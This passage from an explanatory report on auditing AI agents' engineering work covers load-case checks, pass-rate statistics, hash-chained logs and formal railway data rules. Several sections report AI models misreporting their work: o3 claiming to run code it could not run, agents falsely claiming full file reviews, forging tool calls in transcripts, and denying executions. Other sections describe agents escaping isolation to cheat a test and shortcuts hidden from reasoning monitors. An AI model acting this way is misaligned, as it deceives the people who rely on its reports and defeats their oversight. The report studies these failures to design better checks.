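A missing 1.04 factor is much harder to notice because it makes the x forces only 3.8% too low. Nothing in the load data shows that the factor is needed, since the manufacturer sent the correction separately.

Neither mistake would be visible in the list of output files. The tool selects load cases by finding the highest value of each force and moment, and the lowest if it is negative. Multiplying every Fx by the same positive number does not change which case has the highest Fx, so the folder would contain the same files with or without the correction.

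A reviewer can find both errors by following one load through the log. Suppose the delivery gives an Fx of 10 klbs and a sideways force, Fy, of 5 klbs at the same point. The ANSYS file should contain the values in the first row of this table:

| What the script did | Fx in the file | Fy in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Converted the units and multiplied Fx by 1.04 | 4.626e+04 | 2.224e+04 |
| Forgot the factor | 4.448e+04 | 2.224e+04 |
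| Multiplied every force by 1.04 | 4.626e+04 | 2.313e+04 |
| Forgot the unit conversion | 1.040e+01 | 5.000e+00 |

The reviewer should then check that the script calls the tool's unit conversion function before it exports the loads. The factor on Fx needs closer reading. The *API Reference* for ductile-loads lists a function that multiplies all forces and moments, but none that multiplies Fx alone, so the agent's script presumably applied the correction itself. If so, the step most likely to produce an unnoticed error ran in code that an LLM had just written, outside the verified tool.

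The agent also compared the new loads with the previous analysis, but this comparison may not reveal a unit error because the tool converts units automatically when the two sets differ. If the script labels the new loads correctly as klbs but exports them without conversion, the comparison will look normal while the ANSYS files are wrong, so the reviewer has to check the exported files.

Translating the names can also cause a silent error. According to the study, names that the model doesn't contain will stop the analysis. But if the script matches "left" with "starboard", the analysis runs because both names exist, and the loads act on the wrong sides of the engine. That mistake would be visible in the lines of the script that translate the names.

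### How good the evidence is

The agent handled all four changes correctly in 10 out of 10 runs. In the March version, a run had to pass two checks. Software compared the final load values with a reference answer, and Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, read the script to confirm that it dealt with each change. A GKN expert reviewed the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of them.

One of the study's engineers produced the reference answer with the agent's help, and the expert checked it independently before the team used it. If the agent had misread the delivery and both people had missed the mistake, later runs with the same misreading would still have matched the reference and passed. The likelihood of missing such a mistake depends on how the expert checked the answer. Calculating some of the loads directly from the manufacturer's data would be a strong check, and reading through the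 agent's script would be a weaker one.

The expert's full agreement with the judge does not show that the judge can catch errors, because every run was correct and a judge that approved everything would have achieved the same agreement. The team could have tested this by giving the judge scripts with a known fault, such as a missing 1.04 factor. The judge was also the same model as the agent, and the July version acknowledges that a model may favour its own work.

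That version reports stronger checking. The GKN expert defined the reference answer and read the full log and results of every run, and the LLM judge was only an experiment. It also describes a longer task, in which the agent worked alone to prepare the loads, build the stress model and solve it. These runs used different agent software from the engineers' trial and reached the solver through a mock connection to the company's computers, so they are better evidence about preparing the analysis than about the stresses. The March version mentions none of this, and the two versions may describe different sets of ten runs.

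In another test, the team told the agent to stop and report any mismatch between the inputs and the company's procedure, and it did so in all 10 runs. This is useful because a safety reviewer may prefer an agent that asks before it adapts. But an agent that always stopped would also have passed, and Pradas-Gómez and colleagues don't report running the same test on a delivery without a mismatch. The delivery they used also contained all four changes at once. A delivery in the usual format with only the units changed would be a harder test.

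The perfect scores came after several problems during development. Incorrect descriptions of some tools led the agent to fetch the wrong document. Two company documents specified different settings for the same computing job. The smaller Claude models made errors that the team solved by switching to larger ones. The written procedure also left out steps that experienced engineers knew from practice, so the team added them. Such problems are normal when building a system, but the final tests therefore used documents and settings that the team had already improved for the agent.

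### Two engineers, one answer

Two GKN engineers also did the load preparation with the agent. One, who was familiar with agents, asked for a plan, approved its seven steps and inspected the script and files at the end. The other had not worked this way before and requested one small step at a time, checking each result before going on. Their final outputs were identical.

This suggests that a cautious beginner and a confident delegator can reach the same result on this task. Their agreement is weak evidence that the result is correct, because both engineers used the same agent, documents and loads tool. An engineer who processed the delivery without the agent would have given a more independent comparison.

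Pradas-Gómez and colleagues report that it is hard to keep checking an agent that is usually right. During development, they were more tempted to accept its output once a second agent had approved it, and they read the second agent's conclusion before examining the log. They suggest planting errors in the agent's answers, much as airport security systems show screeners images of fictitious weapons to keep them alert, but they have not tested the idea. It would at least let a company measure how many errors its reviewers catch, which it cannot do from a log of approvals.

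### How much ten passes can show

Suppose the agent has a fixed chance p of passing any one run, and the runs are independent. The chance of ten passes in a row is then p¹⁰. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of p at which ten straight passes would happen only 5% of the time:

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

The ten passes therefore support a pass rate of at least about 74%. The true rate may be much higher, but ten runs are too few to show it. An agent that failed one run in four would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

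| Passes in a row, with no failures | 95% lower bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

The study takes the 90% and 99% levels from the aerospace industry's rules for material strength, which require 95% confidence that 90% or 99% of the material exceeds the design value. It recommends three runs during development and at least ten before deployment, with more for critical work. Ten runs is well short of the 29 passes needed for even the 90% level. That minimum may be acceptable where an engineer checks every result properly, but it is too low for an agent whose output goes straight into a stress analysis.

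The comparison with materials is also imperfect. Engineers test many specimens because the metal varies from piece to piece, but ten runs on the same files vary only in the LLM's choices, so even 299 passes would not show how the agent would handle a delivery with a fifth kind of change. According to the July version, the bound applies only to the configuration and scenario tested, and new tests are needed whenever the model, prompt, tools or documents change. A company that wants to show 99% has to make another 299 runs after each such change.

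Results can vary a lot between tasks. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had LLMs write code for 17 finite element tasks, the type of calculation used to find stresses in structures. When Claude Opus 5 ran and revised its own code, the estimated chance, averaged over the tasks, was 96.5% that at least one of three attempts would be correct and 77.1% that all three would be. Most of this code was more demanding than GKN's load script, so these figures can't be used to predict how the GKN agent would perform, but they show why a company should test many different tasks as well as repeating each one.

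### What the log proves and what it leaves open

A complete log written by the software that runs the agent is strong evidence that the code ran on the recorded inputs and returned the recorded outputs. It does not show whether the method, inputs and acceptance limits suit the design.

The selection of load cases is a good example of a question about method. Consider three invented load cases at one point:

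| Load case | Fx | Fy | Fx + Fy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 180 |

The tool keeps A and B, which have the highest individual forces, and drops C unless it is extreme in some other way. If the stress at a critical spot depends on the sum of the two forces, C is the most dangerous case, but ANSYS never receives it. GKN may have good reasons for its selection rule, such as earlier analyses of the same structure. The log would show that the tool applied the rule correctly, but a stress engineer has to decide whether the rule is safe for this part.

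An input can be wrong even if the script handles it as instructed. The 1.04 factor was in the task description, so the agent did not have to discover that the loads needed correcting. If the manufacturer left the instruction out, the log would still show a complete, orderly run, but the forces would be 3.8% too low. If a later delivery already included the correction, the same script would apply it twice. As with the joint efficiency of the pressure vessel, the reviewer has to find out where the value came from.

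Some systems check for such mistakes before the calculation starts. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a structural design agent that runs three checks on each model before analysis. The checks look for misread parameters, such as a span confused with the total length or a load given the wrong direction. An ordinary execution log would record the wrong span without flagging it as an error.

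The acceptance limit depends on the type of load. Aircraft engineers distinguish limit loads, the highest they expect in service, from ultimate loads, which are limit loads multiplied by a safety factor, usually 1.5. A structure must carry limit loads without harmful permanent deformation and ultimate loads without breaking. The loads tool has a field for the type of load, but the field is optional and the ANSYS file does not include it. If an engineer mistakes limit loads for ultimate loads, the forces in the breaking-strength check are a third too low, even though every logged calculation is correct.

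Tests that the agent writes for its own code do not settle these questions either. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which agents finished and submitted wrong code. In 73.1% the agent's tests covered too little of the task, and in 28.5% they contained the same error as the code. An execution log of such a run can accurately record that a test passed. The reviewer also needs to know what value the test compared the result with, and whether that value came from somewhere other than the agent.

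### Blocking numbers that no tool produced

An LLM can misreport the result of a correct calculation, or report a number without running any calculation. Software can look for both errors by comparing the report with the log. *Crystalyse* (Nduma, Park and Walsh, 2025) describes such a check, built into an agent at Imperial College London that proposes new crystalline materials and estimates their stability.

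Whenever a tool returns a number, Crystalyse stores it with its unit, the name of the tool, a hash of the output and the time. Before the user sees an answer, a filter called the render gate sorts the answer's numbers into six categories, such as material properties, derived values and figures from the literature. It then looks for each material property among the stored values, allowing a difference of 0.001.

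According to the methods section, the gate currently only logs material properties that have no stored source and lets them through while the team improves the sorting rules, although the main text says it blocks them. Tests showed the need for improvement, as all eight alarms the gate raised in one set of eight scenarios were false. The gate also flags numbers that the agent correctly calculates from tool outputs, because it cannot yet trace the steps in between. These false alarms would be a serious nuisance in an engineering report, which is full of ratios and margins. One solution is to have a logged tool do those calculations.

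In a larger test of 50 answers, every material property that should have come directly from a tool had a source. Seven answers contained other untraced numbers, which the team considered harmless. For 50 passes out of 50, the formula for repeated passes gives a lower bound of 94% on the pass rate, so the paper's claim that the system "eliminated" made-up properties is too strong. The agent also reported a band gap, which determines the light a material can absorb, of 1.95 electronvolts for a solar cell material. This is puzzling because Nduma and colleagues say that electronic properties would need additional models, and they do not explain in the main text where the number came from.

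Blocking would still be worthwhile for a safety report. It could have stopped the DOME draft's unsupported leak limit, if the gate also accepted values from the design documents. But blocking does not ensure that a traced number is the right one to use. Crystalyse reported three values for how far the compound K₃Y₃Zr₃O₁₂ is from being stable, because its tools generated different possible crystal structures in different runs. The values were 65, 62 and 51 millielectronvolts per atom, where lower means more stable. The lowest did not come from the mode designed for the most thorough search, so a reader who trusted that mode would have missed a more stable structure even though the number was fully traced.

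Derived numbers can also rest on an unstated assumption. The agent predicted that a sodium battery material, Na₃V₂(PO₄)₂F₃, would store 193 milliampere-hours per gram. Given the material's weight, each sodium ion that leaves the crystal during charging contributes about 64, so the prediction appears to be based on all three leaving. If only two can leave in practice, the figure is about 128. A reviewer could trace the arithmetic for either figure, but would need a chemist or an experiment to establish how many ions leave.

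## Who writes the log, and whether it can be trusted

At GKN, the software around the agent wrote the execution log, so the log did not depend on the agent's account. Many audit trails also contain text that the LLM wrote about its work, such as "all tests passed" or "every file reviewed". These self-reports can be true, but several investigations have found LLMs reporting work they had not done.

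### Reports of work that never happened

In a well-known early case, Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behaviour, tested a pre-release version of o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The testers gave o3 no tool for running code, so any claim that it had run code was false. They noticed such claims in conversations with the model, then had another LLM hold many more conversations designed to elicit them.

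In one conversation, a tester asked o3 for a large prime number, and it gave a number that it claimed to have tested with a program. When the tester pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In another, o3 claimed to have run a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer, although it had no laptop. An engineer who found these explanations in a calculation file might well accept them, because people make copying mistakes.

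OpenAI traced o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful during training, according to Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. To test whether newer models report their work accurately, Smyth and colleagues gave 12 LLMs five review tasks, such as a security audit and a decision on whether a payment service was ready for release. Each model's input limit was large enough for it to read all the files for a task.

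The test was lenient, counting a file as read if a single line unique to it reached the LLM. The agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the unread files. The table shows the results for four of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read from every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
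|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok rarely made an explicit false claim, but more than half of its reports would have misled a reader who assumed it had opened every file. Splitting the work among several agents increased the number of files read, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, still did not disclose the gap.

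Agents that falsely claimed a full review after leaving files unread missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read from every file. This comparison combines tasks of different difficulty, which may explain part of the gap. More directly, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

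Smyth and colleagues made their tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. Studies of shorter tasks are more reassuring. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two commercial coding agents ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the researcher could check. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small programming jobs with an obvious shortcut. Most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done.

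One plausible reason for the difference is that reading a hundred files takes far more effort than reading three, but claiming to have read them does not. Reviewing a plant's design documents is closer to the long tasks. Newer models may do better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, though cheating on a task and misreporting it are different faults.

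Evidence from ordinary work falls between these results. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In most of the problems they studied in detail, the agent had made a real edit or run a real test, then claimed more than that work established.

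### What "validated" means

In one of these cases, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error. Biome can print the same summary line alongside error messages, so the stored line was genuine, but the agent's filter could have removed errors printed with it.

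A reviewer therefore needs the full output of a check and its exit status (the number a program returns when it finishes, normally zero for success). The reviewer also needs to know what the check was run on. Another agent in the study by Yang and colleagues reported that a correction was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the previous version of the software. A third agent tested a plug-in with a simulated connection and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plug-in froze as soon as the user tried it.

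Sometimes no check covers the final version. *AgentSWE* (2026) had LLMs build software agents and compared the LLMs' final reports with their recorded actions. Four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents described code as working or verified although it had never run in its final form. One of these four, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was about a file that differed from every version the model had run. Software can catch this by comparing the content hash of the tested file with that of the delivered one.

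The word "validated" in an audit trail can thus have several meanings, depending on who or what wrote it.

| How the entry arises | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| The LLM writes it in a report | The LLM produced the word |
| The LLM writes it through a logging tool | The LLM produced the word at the recorded time |
| Surrounding software writes it after a command the LLM chose | The command ran and returned the recorded output |
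| A separate test system writes it for a file identified by its hash | That file passed that test |

Entries made through a logging tool (the second row) are easy to misread because they have a timestamp, an event number and the same layout as the entries around them, but their content is still a self-report. Every entry should therefore name its writer, and a reviewer should be able to hide the LLM's entries and see what evidence remains.

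The third row gives much better evidence, but the LLM may have chosen an easy test or filtered the output, as in the Biome case. For the fourth row, the agent must be unable to edit the test, the log or the file after testing. An engineer still has to decide whether the test is the right one for the design.

Separating the agent from the log also protects against deliberate forgery. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Smyth and colleagues, citing an investigation by the evaluator METR, report that some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. METR found clearly faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Although this case was extreme, it shows that a transcript containing the model's text can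 also contain fake log entries. The software that runs a tool should write its own entry and store it where the agent cannot reach it.

An independent record can also expose a false denial. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) planted files with the same names as software libraries, so that a program could load the planted file by mistake. After one trial, an agent claimed that no such file had ever run, but a separate audit record listed 19 executions.

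Even a log written entirely by software can mislead an agent if a tool fails without reporting an error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately caused tool failures in 2,100 runs with four agents. Depending on the agent, between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Failures that returned only part of the data were the most dangerous, leading to such answers in up to 38% of runs. When a tool refused access outright, the agent usually reported that it had failed. If a material database should return 40 rows and the log contains 25, a reviewer has good reason to question every number calculated from those rows.

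Software can do some of this checking. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared the agent's work with the tools' outputs and gave the agent feedback on what to correct. The monitor cut the share of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses an LLM, GPT-6 Astra, to compare each claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unsupported. Simply prompting the same LLM to find unfaithful claims caught only 60%. Such a detector would help a lot in deciding which claims to examine first, but it would still miss about one unsupported claim in eight. It also relies on the log, so it cannot correct for an entry that a tool or person got wrong.

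### Reasoning traces as evidence

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and an audit trail can include this text. The reasoning is also a self-report, so it may not explain why the LLM chose a formula or ignored a warning, but it can contain information that the final report leaves out. In the module shadowing study, the planted file ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of the risk somewhere in the full record of 46 trials, but mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports.

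The opposite problem is a shortcut that leaves no trace in the reasoning. The model earns a good grade without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that only works on the grader's test cases. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The detailed figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

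| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, even though its solutions were getting worse. Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall. Both findings come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages are not estimates for Gemini 4 or any other released model.

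To see the effect on a reviewer, suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts in a body of work before such training, and the number then rises by 26%, in line with the rise in signs of shortcuts in the solutions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

A reviewer who found every mention would count about 10% fewer shortcuts than before. The number that escaped the reviewer would have quadrupled.

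A shortcut mentioned in the trace is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a trace that mentions none is poor evidence that the model took none. The value of a trace also depends on how the supplier trained the model, which the engineering firm usually cannot check. Cheng adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when instructed to in tests. A model that is better at this could more easily leave something out of its trace.

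A reviewer who doesn't trust a trace can still use it to find statements to check. In the pressure vessel example, the agent might have written that it chose a joint efficiency of 1.0 because the inspection plan called for full radiography. The reviewer could test the agent's account of its work by looking in the execution log to see whether it ever opened the plan, and could test the claim about the vessel by reading the plan to see whether it calls for full radiography.

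### How a hash chain exposes a change

Even if the right software writes every entry, somebody could change the log later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail that makes such changes detectable by linking the entries in a hash chain. The trail records both technical events, such as a new model version or a changed prompt, and human decisions, such as an approval or a waiver. Each entry has fields for the time, the system and the person or program responsible.

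A single content hash reveals a change to one document. In a chain, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, and H is the function that calculates the hash. Because each hash depends on the previous one, it depends on every earlier entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues use the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

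Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy function shows the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 1. Suppose a log of a containment leak test has three entries, and the leakage limit is 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, as at DOME. The measured leakage is 8,000, so the building fails the test. Somebody later changes the 8,000 to 5,200 so the building appears to pass.

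| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Value after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test pressure (psi) | 10 | 41 | 10 | 41 |
| 2. Measured leakage (cm³/s) | 8,000 | 298 | 5,200 | 489 |
| 3. Inspector's number | 417 | 682 | 417 | 621 |

To check the log, a reviewer's software recalculates every hash, starting at the first entry. If the forger changed only the leakage, the software calculates 489 for the second entry but finds 298 stored there. If the forger also replaced 298 with 489, the second entry passes, but the software calculates 621 for the third and finds 682 stored there. Ojewale and colleagues' program reports the position of the first mismatch, so the reviewer knows where to start looking.

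The toy function would be useless in practice because a forger could find another value with the same hash. A leakage of 5,009 also gives 298, so the forger could enter that number without changing any hash. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function that produces a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

### Why someone else must hold the latest hash

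A forger who controls the whole log can defeat even SHA-256 by changing the leakage and then recalculating every later hash. The log would then contain 41, 489 and 621, and the reviewer's software would find no mismatch. The forger could also delete the third entry and leave a shorter, consistent chain. A chain on its own therefore doesn't support Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replaying it can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log.

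The firm can solve this by giving the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as the regulator or the customer. If the regulator holds 682, a log that now ends in 621 or 298 must have changed. The regulator needs only one number to check all three entries, and that number does not reveal the firm's data. The firm has to send new hashes regularly. If it sends one every evening, somebody could still rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon without causing a mismatch.

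Digital signatures help to establish who wrote a log entry. The writer's software uses a secret key to calculate a code from the entry, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. An outsider who changes the entry cannot produce a valid new signature without the secret key. The firm that owns the key can change the entry and sign it again, so a signature alone does not protect the regulator against the firm. A signature also identifies only the key, so if an agent can use an engineer's key, a valid signature on an approval does not show that the engineer read what was approved.

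A trusted timestamp guards against backdating. The times in an ordinary log come from the firm's own computers, whose clocks an administrator can change. With a trusted timestamp, an outside service receives the hash, adds the time and signs the two together, which proves that the hash existed by that time. A firm that rewrote its leak test record in June could not obtain a new timestamp for March. But the timestamp doesn't show when the test took place, since someone could run a test on Monday and first enter it on Friday.

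Ojewale and colleagues mention signatures and outside timestamping as optional ways to strengthen their design, but their demonstration program uses only the hash chain. A reviewer who hears that a log is "tamper-evident" should ask who holds the keys, who holds the latest hash and how often the firm sends it.

Privacy measures can make the log less useful to an engineer. Ojewale and colleagues allow a log to keep only hashes of the LLM's inputs and outputs, to avoid storing sensitive text. A reviewer can use these hashes to confirm that a given prompt is the one the system used, but cannot recover a prompt that the firm has deleted. For safety work, the firm should keep the full text under restricted access and put its hash in the chain.

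### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain protects only the entries it contains. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, small pieces of software attached to each system send events to the log. If an engineer runs a calculation on a computer without that software, no entry appears, and the chain still passes every check.

Omitting failed runs from a log can make an unsuitable design look acceptable. Suppose such a design has a 5% chance of passing a simulation because of randomness in the simulation. If an agent runs it 20 times independently, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A log containing only the successful run would mislead a reviewer even if every entry were accurate.

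A firm can make it harder to leave runs out of the log by having the test system issue a number before each run starts. If the log contains run 20 but not runs 1 to 19, the reviewer can ask what happened to them. The firm can also restrict the simulation program to a server that logs every use. Reviewers can also check the log against records kept for other purposes. The module shadowing study used file system histories this way, and an engineering reviewer could use the server's usage records or a test machine's cycle counter.

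False entries are harder to deal with because the hash chain protects them just as it protects true ones. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claims by AI agents, recorded in a working audit trail, that they had fixed a fault. Of the claims about code changes, 40% failed the check, though the sample is too small to tell us much about other systems. A hash chain would have confirmed that nobody had altered these false claims since the agents wrote them, but somebody had to look at the code to find out that they were false.

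### False records at the Creusot Forge

People also write false records, as happened at the Creusot Forge in France. The forge, which belonged to the nuclear company Areva, made large steel parts for reactors. Each part had a manufacturing file that described how the forge had made it and gave its test results. Operators and regulators relied on these files because they could not easily repeat the tests on a part already inside a reactor.

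The trouble came to light after Areva tested a vessel head similar to the one for the new Flamanville reactor. The tests, in late 2014, found a zone with too much carbon, which made the steel less tough than expected. The French nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), announced the finding in April 2015. Areva then began a review of the forge's past work, and ASN pressed it to look further back than it first had.

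In May 2016, ASN announced that, according to Areva, the review had found irregularities in the records of about 400 parts made since 1965, about 50 of which were thought to be in service in French reactors. ASN described inconsistencies, modifications and omissions in manufacturing parameters or test results. A hash chain might have exposed a value that somebody changed after it entered the log, but not a value that was false from the start or a result that the forge left out.

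Engineers had to examine the parts because the irregular files did not prove that the parts were unsafe. At Fessenheim 2, the forge had not made the lower shell of a steam generator as described in the file submitted to ASN. ASN suspended the steam generator's certificate in July 2016 and lifted the suspension in March 2018, after examining a technical case for the component. The reactor was shut down throughout.

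For Flamanville, where the problem was the steel rather than a false file, Areva cut up comparable vessel heads for chemical and mechanical tests and used the results to calculate whether a crack could spread through the vessel under severe conditions. In October 2017 ASN concluded that the vessel could go into service, subject to conditions including extra inspections and a limit on how long the head could be used.

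ASN also required the operator, EDF, to review the manufacturing files of the Creusot parts in its other reactors. Such a review can find contradictions between documents, but it would miss false values that were consistent with each other. The tests on vessel heads could find a fault missing from all the documents, because the engineers measured the steel again. A reviewer of AI-generated work can make a similar check at much lower cost when the record includes the original data and a rule precise enough for another program to apply.

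## Records that can be rechecked: validating railway data with formal rules

Railway engineers already write formal rules for signalling data. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) describe how their employer, the French company CLEARSY, used an LLM to draft such rules and conventional software to apply them. Anyone with the data, the rules and the software can repeat the check without the LLM.

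### Why an error in signalling data is dangerous

The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows drivers how fast they may go and brakes the train if they go faster. The onboard computer gets its information from balises, transmitters fixed to the track, and on some lines also by radio. Each new line needs its own data, including the positions of the balises, the gradients and the speed limits. The computer has no other source of information about the track, so it acts on whatever data it receives.

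On 22 December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes changed tracks at La Milesse at 165 km/h, over points designed for 100 km/h. The driver had obeyed the display, which allowed 170 km/h. Nobody was hurt. BEA-TT, the French office that investigates land transport accidents, traced the cause to an operator who had typed 170 into a data file where the paper plan gave 100 (*Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse (72)*, 2021).

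Two people then checked the file against the plans, and both missed the mistake, probably because 170 km/h is the usual limit for such crossings on French high-speed lines. A subcontractor checked the speeds again at the next stage, but compared them with the typed file. An automated check then used the data the subcontractor had just approved. Bench tests confirmed that the system sent the stored speed to the train, but not that the speed was right. A log of all these checks could have been complete and accurate without giving a reviewer any warning.

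BEA-TT recommended formal methods for validating such data. These methods use mathematical logic to show that something has a required property.

### One rule and two data sets

CLEARSY writes its rules in the B mathematical language, which consists of set theory, logic and arithmetic. One rule concerns balises, which engineers install in groups. In words, any two balises that belong to the same group and lie on the same stretch of track must be at least 5 m apart. In ordinary logical notation (the software has its own syntax), the rule is:

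∀ a, b: (a ≠ b ∧ group(a) = group(b) ∧ edge(a) = edge(b) ∧ pos(a) ≤ pos(b)) ⇒ pos(b) − pos(a) ≥ 5

Here ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". An edge is a stretch of track between two junctions or other nodes, and pos is a balise's distance in metres from the start of its edge. Consider two invented data sets for one group on one edge:

| Balise | Position in data set 1 | Position in data set 2 |
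|---|---|---|
| B1 | 120 m | 120 m |
| B2 | 125 m | 123 m |
| B3 | 131 m | 131 m |

Data set 1 passes because its three gaps are 5, 6 and 11 m. Data set 2 fails because B1 and B2 are only 3 m apart. The software reports that pair as a counterexample, so an engineer knows where to look.

A group of n balises on one edge has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the software checks them all. An OK verdict therefore proves that this data set satisfies the rule, assuming the software works correctly. The check takes about seven seconds on one of CLEARSY's demonstration databases. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (2012) reports that checking 100,000 data items against 200 rules by hand usually took more than six months.

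CLEARSY's software returns OK, KO (a violation) or NONE, which means the data contain nothing the rule applies to. In logic, a statement about all balises is automatically true if there are no balises, so a simpler checker would return OK for an empty file. With NONE, a reviewer can see that no check took place.

### What CLEARSY built and observed

The data come from CLEARSY's railway simulator, which stores training and demonstration scenarios in a database. A converter turns the database into structured files, and the CLEARSY Data Solver, a commercial program, applies the rules to them. Claude drafted the rules and helped write the converter. Engineers are reviewing its work, but Lecomte and Germain have not yet published how much of it the engineers accepted or rejected.

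Claude has drafted 82 rules. The team applied the first 42 to a data set with deliberately planted errors:

| Verdict | Rules |
|---|---|
| OK | 28 |
| KO | 7 |
| NONE | 7 |

Each KO matched a planted error, so we know that seven of the rules can catch an error. The 28 OK verdicts are weaker evidence that the rules work, because a badly written rule that accepts everything would also return OK. Lecomte and Germain do not say how many errors the team planted, so the share caught is unknown. A good test would plant at least one error for every rule.

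The team also ran three rules on a realistic but small database with six balises, and all three returned OK. It has not yet run all 82 rules on its three realistic databases. The published results cover at most 45 of the rules.

In the one documented case of the software stopping an LLM's error, the simulator rejected a scenario file written by Claude. The file's syntax was correct, but it lacked the required fingerprints (content hashes). The check kept an invalid file out of the project, but it was not a formal rule, and it would have passed a file with valid fingerprints and a badly placed balise. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well the rules catch dangerous data.

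Lecomte and Germain also mention mistakes in Claude's drafts that the software or a reviewer caught, such as confusing a position along one edge with a position along the whole line. They don't report how many mistakes were caught or estimate how many got through.

### The proposed loop

CLEARSY has so far used the LLM mainly to build the system. Lecomte and Germain also propose a way for signalling engineers to use it in daily work:

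1. An engineer asks for a change in ordinary language.
2. The LLM looks up the data and proposes a specific edit.
3. The solver applies the affected rules to the edited data.
4. The LLM explains the verdict, and the engineer accepts or rejects the edit.
5. A log stores the proposal together with the verdict.

This blueprint is only partly built. The LLM can already read and edit the simulator's database through a logged connection, but the tools that would let it start the solver and explain a failure do not exist yet, and neither does the log of proposals and verdicts. Lecomte and Germain therefore have no data on how often engineers would accept a bad edit.

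An entry in such a log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Move balise B2 from 125 m to 123 m |
| Proposed by | LLM, with its version |
| Data | Content hash of the edited data set |
| Rule and checker | Minimum distance rule and solver, with their versions |
| Verdict | KO: B1 and B2 are 3 m apart |
| Decision | Rejected, with the engineer's name and the date |

The blueprint refers only to the proposal and the verdict. A reviewer also needs the data, the rule and the solver version to repeat the check, so the log should identify all three and the firm should keep copies.

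### Why a rerunnable check is stronger evidence

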